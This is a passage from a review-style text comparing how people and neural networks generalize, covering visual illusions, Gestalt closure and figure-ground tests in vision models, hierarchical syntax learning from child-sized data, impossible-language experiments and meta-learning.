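luminance = illumination × reflectance

where reflectance is the share of light that the surface reflects. The eye receives only the luminance, so a viewer who wants to know how light the surface is has to rely on expectations about lighting.

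Suppose both patches have a luminance of 30 and the illumination is either normal (100) or dim (50). Each patch could be a dark grey that reflects 30% of normal light or a paler grey that reflects 60% of dim light. The first patch lies on a background with a luminance of 80. The light can't be dim, because the background would have to reflect 160% of it, so the patch must reflect 30%. The second patch lies on a background with a luminance of 15, which fits either kind of lighting. If the viewer gives dim light a probability of 0.4, the patch's expected reflectance is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 42%, so it looks lighter than the first. This inference would often be correct in a natural scene, because a shadow darkens neighbouring surfaces together.

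Not every illusion needs this kind of explanation. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes Mach bands, an exaggerated contrast at the boundary between light and dark areas, to processing in the retina. That processing may have evolved to suit natural scenes, but it doesn't estimate the lighting. The checker-shadow illusion is better evidence that the visual system estimates lighting. Two squares of a checkerboard have the same luminance, but the one in a visible shadow looks lighter.

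### Finding out what a network "sees"

Some networks output images, such as those that remove noise from photographs or fill in missing parts. If such a network receives two equal grey patches, one on a dark background and one on a light background, and makes the one on the dark background lighter, its output resembles the human illusion. But a network that only sharpens edges would do the same, without any assumption about lighting. A network could also copy both patches correctly because its training rewards exact copies, even if its internal features represent them differently.

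Researchers can examine a network's internal features by training a probe on ordinary pictures and then applying it to an illusion. But a correct answer from the probe can be misleading. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (Kim, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who gave AlexNet a new output unit and trained it to tell fat rectangles from thin ones. It also succeeded when only fragments at the corners suggested the rectangle. Baker and colleagues then added random noise to the images to find out which pixels affected the answer. Pixels along the missing edges affected people's answers, but they found no such effect for AlexNet, so the corners alone may have been enough. Kim and colleagues object that this method identifies influential parts of the image, not what the network represents internally.

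Vision-language models can answer questions about an illusion in words, but their training data may include descriptions of it. The question can also be ambiguous. "Which circle is bigger?" could refer to the circles' real sizes or to how they look, so a model might answer "neither" because it is immune to the illusion or because it learned the textbook explanation.

### Brightness, colour and motion

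Brightness illusions have appeared in several kinds of network. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) cites earlier work in which convolutional filters adapted to natural images reproduced simple brightness illusions. Networks that rebuild pictures from their edges reproduced illusions in which a colour or brightness seems to fill a surface. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, showed human-like shifts in brightness. These results suggest that general learning from images can produce such illusions, but Yang and colleagues point out that the way a network compresses and rebuilds an image may contribute to them. They also describe networks that closely matched human judgments of illusions after training on those judgments. Because these networks learned from human judgments directly, the match doesn't show whether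 training on natural images would have given them the same bias.

In the Rotating Snakes illusion, circular patterns in a still picture seem to turn. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the pattern's contrasts and to tiny involuntary eye movements. PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video, makes no eye movements. Yet *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (Biscione and Bowers, 2022) cites a 2018 study in which PredNet appeared to perceive illusory motion. Learning to predict movement may therefore be enough to produce such an effect. But a network trained on moving scenes might predict some movement in any still picture, so it also needs to be tested on similar patterns that look still to people.

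### Reporting illusions that are not there

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical circle surrounded by large ones. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) used this and 13 other illusions to test whether models rely on their training text. For each illusion, the researchers made an altered version in which the apparent difference was real, so the circle that looked larger was in fact larger. They also made versions without the surrounding shapes. They asked the models separate questions about each figure's actual and apparent features.

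The table gives the percentage of pictures for which both answers were right. For each model, the last two rows include only illusions whose genuine version that model had answered correctly, which left 21 pictures for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5.

| Picture | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusion | 62.5% | 75.0% | 60.7% |
| Altered, with a real difference | 100% | 14.3% | 0% |
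| Altered, without the surrounding shapes | 100% | 52.4% | 11.8% |

On genuine illusions, the models seemed to do about as well as people or better, particularly with colour, where people often misjudged what was really in the picture. On the altered pictures, GPT-4o and Claude were usually right about how the figures appeared but wrong about what they were really like. In the Ebbinghaus case, for example, a model could correctly answer that one circle looked larger but wrongly answer that the two were the same size.

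Shinozaki and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o may have answered from prior knowledge about illusions. This explanation fits Claude less well, because Claude made nearly as many errors when the surrounding shapes were missing. Claude may have had trouble with abstract figures in general, or it may have tended to answer that two things were the same, which would make it score well on genuine illusions. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a test that uses only genuine illusions could not distinguish perception from memory.

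### Image generators and human judgments of naturalness

Fukiage tested perceptual priors without using words. During training, a diffusion model receives an image with added noise and learns to predict the noise or the clean image. Its average prediction error roughly measures how improbable the image is given what the model has learned. The raw error doesn't measure naturalness well because it also depends on how complicated the image is. For example, deleting a shadow can reduce the error even though it makes the scene less natural.

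The experiment therefore compared pairs of images with nearly the same content:

change in error = L(altered image) − L(original image)

People rated each image from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (natural), and the human measure was the drop in their average rating. If a generator's prior is similar to people's, its error should rise most for the changes that people find most unnatural.

One set of 280 pairs used the Thatcher illusion. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. People's ratings fell by 2.73 standard deviations for upright faces and 1.09 for inverted ones. Across 25 image and video generators, the median increase in error was 2.24 standard deviations for upright faces and 0.84 for inverted ones. Across individual pairs, the median correlation between generators and people was 0.75,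 and the highest was 0.84. Much of this correlation came from the average difference between upright and inverted faces. With that difference removed, the median correlation was 0.41, so generators were worse at predicting which particular faces people would find strange.

Another 288 pairs contained errors in shadows, reflections or the direction of light. The median correlation was lower, at 0.33, although the best model reached 0.64. Generators and people both reacted strongly when a teapot's shadow was turned the wrong way, and much less when the object had no distinctive outline. Reflections of the wrong colour bothered people much more than they affected generators. Larger generators were more sensitive to altered reflections but did not agree more closely with people about them.

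The five best generators matched human ratings more closely than the five best image encoders, which turn images into features but do not generate them. On faces, the median correlation was 0.82 for the generators and 0.66 for the encoders. This comparison favours the generators in one respect, because the distance between an encoder's features measures how much an image has changed but not whether it has become less natural. A generator trained only on ImageNet reached 0.58, so training on a special collection of faces was not necessary. But many of the other generators learned from collections that people had selected or refined, and Fukiage acknowledges that the study cannot separate what these models learned about natural scenes from what they learned about human preferences.

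### Grouping principles and the closure measure

A visual system also has to decide which parts of an image belong together. In the early twentieth century, the Gestalt psychologists described several principles that people seem to follow:

- **Proximity:** people group elements that are close together.
- **Similarity:** people group elements that look alike, for example in colour or shape.
- **Good continuation:** people see elements that lie along a smooth line or curve as one contour.
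- **Closure:** people see a complete shape even when parts of its outline are missing.

The Gestalt psychologists thought these principles were mostly innate, but a learner might discover them from experience, because parts of the same object in natural scenes tend to be close together, look alike and have smooth edges. Biscione and Bowers cite a study in which a grouping rule calculated from natural images accurately predicted how well people detected contours.

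The standard test of closure in networks uses a complete triangle, three corner fragments in the right positions (aligned), and the same fragments with each corner turned the wrong way (disordered). Let f(x) be the list of features that a network produces for image x. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

sim(x, y) = f(x) · f(y) / (|f(x)| |f(y)|)

and the closure measure is

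C = sim(aligned, complete) − sim(disordered, complete)

For example, if the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, C is 0.2. A positive value means the network treats the aligned fragments as more like a triangle. It does not prove that the network fills in the missing edges, because the aligned fragments are pieces of the complete triangle and may share more of its lines.

### Closure in networks trained on natural scenes

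Kim and colleagues used this measure to test whether closure depends on training images. Inception, trained on natural photographs, showed closure, and C rose as the visible edges grew longer. Human performance also improves gradually with edge length.

They then trained the same architecture on 1.2 million images of random noise, and C stayed at zero. A network trained on photographs with shuffled pixels also showed no closure. Because the test images were the same for every network, shared lines alone cannot explain these differences. An untrained network showed a weak effect, which must have come from its architecture and random weights. A network trained on real photographs with random labels showed a weaker effect than the standard one, so both the images and the task of naming them seem to contribute. This is good evidence that closure, as defined by C, can come from training on natural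 images, at least in a convolutional network that already has a slight tendency towards it.

### Mixed evidence for other kinds of grouping

Biscione and Bowers tested a wider range of principles by adapting an experiment in which people search for the odd picture among four. Suppose two pictures each contain one dot, in slightly different places. A second dot added at the same position in both doesn't by itself help to tell them apart, but the dots may now be close together in one picture and far apart in the other. People found the odd picture about 0.38 seconds faster when the added dots created this difference in proximity. They were also faster when the dots created a difference in orientation or made a straight line, which is related to good continuation.

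For networks, the researchers measured the distance D between the features of two pictures, before and after the addition:

configural effect = (D_after − D_before) / (D_after + D_before)

For instance, if the distance rises from 4 to 6, the effect is 0.2. A positive value means the added dot makes the pictures easier to tell apart, as it does for people.

The convolutional networks among the 16 responded to proximity, orientation and straight lines much as people did, but only at the output layer. With more complex line drawings, most networks showed the effect for only a few sets of pictures. None showed grouping at an early or intermediate stage. Psychologists usually assume that grouping comes before recognition and makes it easier, so a network that groups lines only at its output layer may be producing a similar result in a different way.

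In *Finding Closure*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to nine convolutional networks. They used broken outlines and Kanizsa figures, in which discs with missing wedges make people see the edges of a shape that is not there.

| Test | Measure | Networks showing closure |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle outlines with gaps | C | 7 of 9 |
| Kanizsa triangles | C | 6 of 9 |
| Square outlines with gaps | Configural effect | 8 of 9 |
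| Kanizsa squares | Configural effect | 5 of 9 |

Whether a network showed closure depended heavily on the test, so a claim that a particular network does or does not have closure means little without naming the test. ResNet-50 showed closure only on the two configural tests, and SqueezeNet only on the other two. Only VGG16 and DenseNet-121 showed it on all four. VGG16 showed closure on triangles with up to 90% of each side missing, but on squares only with up to 20% missing. All six positive results on Kanizsa triangles were small.

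Naming incomplete shapes was even harder for the networks. Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a new output layer on each of the same nine networks to recognize complete polygons with 3 to 12 sides. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed just 10% of each side. The networks' features may therefore have some of the similarity that C measures but not be reliable enough to identify the whole shape. However, the new output layers were trained on only 320 complete polygons and may have come to rely on unbroken lines. The researchers also did not test people, who might struggle to tell 11 sides from 12.

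### Failures on illusory contours

Networks fail most clearly on abutting gratings, in which two sets of parallel lines meet but are offset. People see an edge where the line ends meet, although no line is drawn there. In *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which Fan and colleagues drew handwritten digits this way and evaluated 109 convolutional networks and transformers. The vast majority did little better than guessing.

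When networks are trained on ordinary digits and tested on striped ones, some of their failures may come from the unfamiliar kind of image rather than from the illusory contours. People, however, recognize the striped digits without special training. Fish, birds and rodents also perceive illusory contours, so the ability doesn't seem to require anything specifically human.

One possible explanation is that most of these networks process an image in a single forward pass. In the brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and physiological studies suggest that this feedback contributes to illusory contours. Zhang, Yang and colleagues built a network with feedback connections and report that it recognized the striped digits much better than existing models. But they also trained it to find edges and gave it features at several scales. They found that these features were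 essential, so feedback alone cannot explain the improvement.

PredNet provides some further support for this explanation. Biscione and Bowers cite a 2020 study in which PredNet responded to illusory contours similarly to the visual cortex. But PredNet differs from ordinary image classifiers in both architecture and training objective, and either difference could explain the similarity.

### Global arrangement in self-supervised transformers

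Masked autoencoders are self-supervised networks that learn to rebuild hidden patches of an image, which should train them to relate distant parts of a scene. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of vision transformers trained this way. Attention heads in these networks determine which patches exchange information. In some heads, the activity separated a Kanizsa triangle from its background when the discs were aligned but not when they were disordered. Other activity patterns were consistent with grouping by proximity and good continuation.

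These maps are suggestive, but the researchers chose which heads to display, so they also built a numerical test of sensitivity to global arrangement. Each trial contained a photograph and two synthetic versions that kept its local textures but scrambled its overall layout. People saw the three images for 800 milliseconds and picked the most different one. The researchers took each network's answer to be the image whose features were farthest on average from those of the other two.

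Most networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs did worse than people, while masked autoencoders and CLIP did much better and sometimes beat people. Masked training also greatly improved a convolutional network, so the effect did not depend on using a transformer. Further training on classification reduced the scores again. In one network trained this way, keeping only the most active 20% of units raised the score from 69.8% to 94.6%, which suggests that the network still had the information but that it had less influence on the final features.

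This test does not measure closure or any other Gestalt principle. The same synthesis program produced both scrambled images, so a network could pick out the photograph by detecting traces of that process. Superhuman scores are therefore weak evidence of superhuman perception of global form. Li and colleagues describe the link between their test and Gestalt perception as correlational.

### Locating figure and ground

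Seeing a shape also involves deciding which side of an edge is the object, or figure, and which is the background, or ground. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* tested whether transformers make this distinction from shape or from texture. In this 2026 study, the researchers trained linear probes on photographs to calculate the probability that a patch belongs to the figure:

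p(figure) = σ(w · f + b)

where f contains the patch's features, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. They then replaced the textures in the photographs with random ones, without retraining the probes.

Probes for most of the 25 transformers still worked well, so the features must contain information about shape. Probes on untrained transformers did much worse, so the architecture alone was not enough. The probes also strongly tended to label the middle of a picture as figure, probably because photographers put objects there. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers used artificial shapes that avoided the centre or covered unusual proportions of the image. Most models still favoured surrounded regions and convex ones (those that bulge outwards), as people do. The models showed no clear preference for symmetrical regions, although people also use symmetry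 as a cue.

The information was usually strongest in the middle layers. Biscione and Bowers found grouping only at the output, but they measured the total distance between a network's features for two images. A trained probe can find information that occupies a small part of those features and barely affects that distance. As with the probes for physical events, a probe's success does not show that the network uses the information.

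Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, came closer to testing this by changing a network's internal activity. They took 10,000 pictures of darts, which are triangles with a notch cut into one side, hid the notch, and had BEiT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden patches, complete each picture. BEiT usually produced a solid triangle, which the researchers interpreted as a preference for convex figures.

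To locate the source of this preference, they calculated how much each attention head pushed the output towards a filled or an open notch. One head in the first layer consistently pushed it towards a filled notch. When they reduced that head's activity to 30% of normal, BEiT tended to leave the notch open. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the head changed the completed picture. But the darts were black on white, so a general tendency to fill gaps with black could look like a preference for convexity. Reversing the colours would help separate the two.

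### Natural images and training objectives

The strongest evidence for learning from natural images comes from studies that changed only the training. Kim and colleagues' networks did not show closure when trained on noise, and untrained transformers contained much less information about figure and ground than trained ones. Emergentists would expect both results. As with object permanence, neither result shows that individual people learn these principles. Photographs are also an unrepresentative sample of natural scenes, as the bias towards the centre of the picture shows.

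The training objective also matters. Masked training generally favours sensitivity to global arrangement, and classification tends to weaken it, but knowing only that a network is self-supervised is not enough to predict the result. Biscione and Bowers found that their self-supervised networks were less human-like than convolutional ones, and Li and colleagues found that DINOv2, which combines masked training with another self-supervised objective, did worse than masked autoencoders. The effect of classification also varies, since DeiT III, a transformer trained to recognize objects, separated figure from ground much better than the others trained for that task.

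The missing effects are harder to interpret. Networks have trouble with abutting gratings and show no clear preference for symmetrical figures, which could mean that people have built-in constraints the networks lack. Emergentists can answer that still photographs are a poor substitute for moving through a world of solid objects, where surfaces regularly hide and reveal one another. Biscione and Bowers suggest both training networks in an interactive three-dimensional world and trying different architectures. Training otherwise identical networks in such a world, with and without feedback connections, would test the two explanations together.

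## Comparing how people and networks extend rules in language and sequences

Words come in sequence, but many rules of grammar depend on how they group into phrases. To find out whether a learner has noticed the grouping, researchers use training examples that fit two rules and test sentences for which the rules give different answers. Training examples for Boolean rules about objects can be ambiguous in the same way, but in language the choice is often between a rule about word order and a rule about structure.

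### Questions with a relative clause

English speakers can turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "can" or "has") to the front, so "The child can read" becomes "Can the child read?" A learner could form this question with either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

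The rules give different questions when the subject contains a relative clause. For "The boy who has talked can read", the hierarchical rule gives "Can the boy who has talked read?" and the linear rule gives "Has the boy who talked can read?" Children hear few questions that distinguish the rules, yet they very rarely make the linear mistake. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which children aged three to five made many errors, but mostly ones that fit the hierarchical rule, such as "Can the boy who has talked can read?" Some linguists conclude that children have an innate bias for hierarchical structure. Others think children could infer the structure from the rest of what they hear.

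Yedetore and colleagues tested the second idea by training transformers and LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) on about 8.5 million words of transcribed speech to children. This is near the low end of what American children hear by age three, which is roughly 10 to 33 million words. The networks learned by predicting the next word, and most did well on a general test of grammar.

The networks then chose between six versions of each question. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", a question could start with "has" or "did", and it could leave out the original "has", the original "did" or neither. Two of the six versions follow only the hierarchical rule, so random choices would pick one of them a third of the time. The LSTMs did so 26% of the time and the transformers 27%. Both most often chose questions of the form "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?"

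In a second experiment, the networks learned from 10,870 pairs of statements and questions. They nearly always chose the right first word of the question for new pairs from the same source, but on sentences with relative clauses they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually moved the same auxiliary wherever it appeared, so the linear rule only partly describes what they learned.

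These results fit the structured account's prediction that networks trained from scratch have biases that are too weak. Yedetore and colleagues favour the view that children need a hierarchical bias, although they cannot rule out that some other general-purpose learner would succeed. The networks received only written words. A child also hears intonation and often knows what the speaker means, and either could help the child work out which words belong together.

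### Pretraining and child-sized text

Yedetore and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks trained on large collections of web text did well on questions of this kind. Those studies used different architectures and tests, so the text may not be the only reason for the networks' success. The training objective can also matter. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes an experiment in which networks trained with a more realistic objective learned the hierarchical rule from data that had previously led networks to a linear one. But Yedetore and colleagues' networks failed even when trained to predict the next word, as language models are, so a realistic objective is not always enough.

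Language models learn from far more text than people do. Even one trillion tokens is about 10,000 times the 100 million words at the top of the range estimated for people. Griffiths and colleagues note that language models are much less impressive when they learn from only as much text as people do.

In the BabyLM challenge, held yearly since 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One aim, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), is to make experiments on models more relevant to people. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

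The limits apply to distinct text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) notes that a network may repeat its text to process 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the larger one. Not all of the text is what a child would hear. Child-oriented material made up 39% of it in the first edition and 70% in the second, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025).

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives results for networks trained on 100 million words under the 2026 rules. The table compares the organisers' GPT-2 baseline with the paper's best network, which learns how to divide words into pieces as it trains.

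| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 baseline | Best network in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| Additional language tests (BLiMP supplement) | 50% | 65.0% | 68.7% |
| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Keeping track of objects (Entity) | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |
| Properties of things (COMPS) | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 37.5% | 36.6% | 40.0% |

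The networks learned a good deal of grammar but little about the world, according to one team's own measurements rather than the competition's final results. Good scores on a grammar test do not guarantee that a network will choose the hierarchical rule, since Yedetore and colleagues' networks did well on a test based on BLiMP but still failed on questions. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 challenge ranked networks separately on language tasks and on similarity to people.

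*BabyBabelLM* cites a study of English, French and German in which training language models on speech to children did not consistently improve their grammar.

### Languages that people are not supposed to be able to learn

Noam Chomsky and two colleagues claimed in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" because they learn possible and impossible human languages equally easily. If people have innate constraints on grammar and models do not, models should have no difficulty learning languages that break those constraints.

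To test this, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on several altered versions of the English text from BabyLM. Some versions shuffled the words, and others reversed all or part of each sentence. In a third group, a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural appeared four words or four tokens after the verb, so the network had to count. Each group had a control version that was close to ordinary English.

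They measured learning by perplexity, which is

exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(w_i | earlier tokens)]

where N is the number of tokens and w_i is token i. A perplexity of 20 means that the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

GPT-2 had lower perplexity on ordinary English than on any of the shuffled languages. Random shuffles were the hardest, followed by shuffles that used one fixed order for each sentence length. Shuffling words within small windows raised perplexity less than shuffling them within large ones. The gaps in perplexity were much smaller for reversed sentences and smallest for the counting rules. In a closer test, GPT-2 predicted the markers best when they came right after the verb, but it also learned to predict them four places later. Kallini and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bias for information locality, the tendency for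 words that help predict one another to be close together.

Some of these gaps are better evidence of a bias than others. A fixed, reversible rearrangement leaves the probability of each whole sentence unchanged, so a perfect learner would reach the same perplexity as on English. Any gap must therefore come from the network or from too little training. A random shuffle destroys information, so even a perfect learner would find the shuffled text harder to predict than English.

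### The dispute over impossible languages

In a 2025 article, Futrell and Mahowald used such results to argue that language models have biases that align with human language. They think that studying what models learn can improve linguistic theory, but that models do not replace it.

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) replied that GPT-2 had learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. In their view, the others were harder for uninteresting reasons. Random shuffles have no word order to learn, and a language with a different order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They argue that success on any impossible language counts against the models as models of human language, because people are supposed to have a bias that prevents them from learning such languages.

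Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the test with nine real languages and six alterations. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, which is close to chance. It usually learned the real language more easily than a version with neighbouring words swapped, but in seven of nine languages it did not learn the real language more easily than a version with whole sentences reversed. Perplexity also differed more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions.

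This is reasonable evidence that the earlier result depends on details of the experiment. Ziv and colleagues divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings. The computing time they report also implies that they trained each version once, compared with five times for Kallini and colleagues, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

Larger models have even less trouble with impossible languages. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with models of up to 14 billion weights. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on altered English than on the matching control.

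| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

Random shuffles were the exception to the effect of size. Within the Qwen family, the gap for random shuffles grew from 33.6% for the smallest model to 39.3% for the largest. But the larger models had learned ordinary language before the researchers trained them on the altered text. They may only have had to learn to convert one into the other, so the study does not show which languages a large untrained network would learn easily.

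In their 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald say that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribed the original study, in which every impossible language was harder to learn than its control. More importantly, they reject the requirement that a useful model must fail to learn impossible languages. They cite an experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. They argue that the models show that the biases needed for learning language can be soft preferences, many of them useful outside language, and that such biases may still be innate.

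The reply argues convincingly that a model can be informative without sharing every human limit. It does not show that the models' biases are human-like, and Ziv and colleagues' results weaken the claim that those biases reliably favour real languages. The evidence about people is also weak. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, note that raising children with only an impossible language would be unethical, and that participants in artificial-language experiments already know a real one. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) cites work on the brain, in which language networks became inhibited when people processed impossible structures. It also objects that Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages without explaining why one is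 more impossible than another.

Nearly equal learning curves may also matter less than they seem to, because repeated transmission can turn a weak bias into a strong regularity, as the work on iterated learning showed. A language that is only slightly harder to learn could therefore disappear over many generations. Ziv and colleagues suggest including repeated transmission in future tests.

### Instructions made of invented words

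Invented words reduce the influence of a language people already know. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) asked people to translate instructions made of these words into rows of coloured circles. Some words stood for a colour and others worked as functions, for example by repeating a colour. People learned the functions from very few examples, applied them to new words and combined them in ways the examples had not shown.

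Two further experiments revealed three biases. People tended to assume that each word stands for exactly one circle, that the circles follow the order of the words, and that a new word refers to something that does not yet have a name. If "dax" means a red circle and "wif" a green one, someone with these biases would translate "dax wif" as red then green, although the examples equally allow green then red. Assuming that each word stands for one circle would cause a mistake if a new word meant "repeat".

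Griffiths and colleagues report that standard neural networks do not reliably combine familiar parts in new ways, even after training on perfectly regular data. Meta-learning, in which a network practices on many related tasks, makes even small networks much more human-like. Griffiths and colleagues add that such networks capture the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models, because people do not always follow strict rules. However, researchers choose the practice tasks, so this success does not show that a network would develop the same biases from a child's experience.

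### Variety and repetition in training

The examples a learner sees can also determine whether it learns a rule at all. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, tested this with 530 people across several experiments. Each person saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to choose the correct digit. During training, the ring always contained a copy of the central picture, and the correct digit was three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody explained this rule, so people could either discover it or memorize the digit that went with each picture.

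The researchers varied how often pictures repeated by making the probability of the k-th most common picture proportional to 1/k^α. When α was 0, all 150 training trials showed different central pictures. When α was 4, one picture appeared 139 times. Small transformers learned a version of the same task.

Two tests separated the strategies. One used new pictures, so a correct answer required the rule (in-context learning). The other used familiar pictures without a copy in the ring, so a correct answer required memory (in-weight learning). Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

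| Training | Test | People | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures different | New pictures | 85.7% | About 100% |
| All pictures different | Recall | 7.3% | About 10% |
| One picture dominates | New pictures | 17.0% | About 10% |
| One picture dominates | Recall | 97.4% | About 100% |

People and transformers both switched from using the rule to using memory at an α of about 1, and very few of either learned both strategies. A second group of 120 people showed the same pattern. When half the trials used varied pictures and half used repeated ones, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers learned both strategies.

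Part of this similarity follows from the task, since people who saw each picture only once had little chance to memorize it. The result with repeated pictures is more informative, because most people missed the rule even though it worked on every one of those trials. The similarity also does not extend to all networks, since LSTMs and simple feed-forward networks learned the training trials but could not apply the rule to new pictures.

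People and the transformer applied the rule differently. One part of the transformer linked all seven pictures at once, each to the digit three steps away, and another part searched for the picture that matched the central one. People who had to uncover the display with a mouse usually found the matching picture first and then moved to its digit, so they linked only that pair.

People and transformers differed when varied and repeated pictures came in separate blocks. People who saw the varied pictures first applied the rule better than people who saw the repeated ones first, and their recall was just as good. Transformers lost their first strategy as they learned the second, in either order. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield conclude that only people benefit from a well-chosen order. But starting with variety was not significantly better than alternating the two kinds of block, so their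 results support a weaker claim, that starting with repetition can stop people from finding a rule.

People also had far less practice, with 120 to 150 training trials, while each transformer processed 640,000 examples. Many entrants in the first BabyLM challenge tried to arrange their training text in a helpful order, but none was particularly successful. The main transformers in the picture study had only two layers, but versions with up to ten layers also failed to learn both strategies when picture frequencies followed the 1/k^α pattern. All of these transformers were fairly small and had no pretraining, and the researchers caution that greater scale or pretraining could change whether a network uses a rule or memory.

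## Tracing a difference to its cause and judging what it shows

A network and a person may generalize differently because of the network's training data, objective, architecture or starting weights. To find out which, a researcher can train networks that differ in only one of these and check whether the difference from people changes. For example, Geirhos and colleagues trained one architecture first on ordinary photographs and then, separately, on repainted ones, and its shape bias was 22% with the first set and 81% with the second.

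Many comparisons do not isolate a cause in this way. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers tend to compare networks that differ in architecture, learning rule and objective at once, so they cannot tell why one network matches people better than another.

Researchers can rarely run the same kind of experiment on people. They cannot change a child's architecture and can change only a little of the child's experience. A controlled comparison therefore usually explains why the network behaves as it does, but not why people do.

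### Architecture and starting weights in 430 networks

Bencomo and colleagues tested each architecture with both random and meta-learned starting weights. The table gives more of their results for concepts such as "red and striped". Each row covers the same seven combinations of architecture and input format.

| Labelled examples | Starting weights | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Gap in points |
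|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Random, 200 steps | 63.5% | 73.4% | 9.9 |
| 5 | Meta-learned, 1 step | 82.3% | 85.8% | 3.5 |
| 10 | Random, 200 steps | 77.5% | 85.9% | 8.4 |
| 10 | Meta-learned, 1 step | 93.5% | 94.7% | 1.2 |
| 15 | Random, 200 steps | 85.9% | 90.8% | 4.9 |
| 15 | Meta-learned, 1 step | 95.5% | 96.5% | 1.0 |

The gap nearly disappears with ten or more examples, partly because accuracies near 100% leave less room for differences. With ten examples, the worst combination made 1.6 times as many errors as the best after ordinary training, and 1.2 times as many after meta-learning. The gap also shrank by this measure, but less.

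How much architecture matters can depend on the starting weights. In another task, the networks saw five handwritten examples of each of 20 characters and had to classify new ones. After ordinary training, a convolutional network scored 73.6% and a transformer 11.9%. Meta-learning raised these scores to 94.9% and 89.6%, shrinking the difference from 62 points to 5, but the LSTM still scored only 26.0%. When the practice tasks for meta-learning used only ancient alphabets, the convolutional network still scored 89.8%, but the transformer fell to 55.4%.

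These results do not isolate the starting weights completely, because the meta-learning method also learned how to change them. For each new task, it calculated

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

where θ is the list of starting weights, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is a list of learned step sizes, one for each weight. The symbol ⊙ means that each step size multiplies the matching item in the other list. To separate the two influences, one could combine the learned step sizes with random starting weights.

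All the architectures failed on tasks far from those they had practised. In one version of the remainder task, the networks practised with divisors from 1 to 20 and then had to learn functions with divisors from 21 to 40. Every meta-trained network had a mean squared error above 50 on the new divisors. Always answering with a function's average remainder would give an error of about 80.

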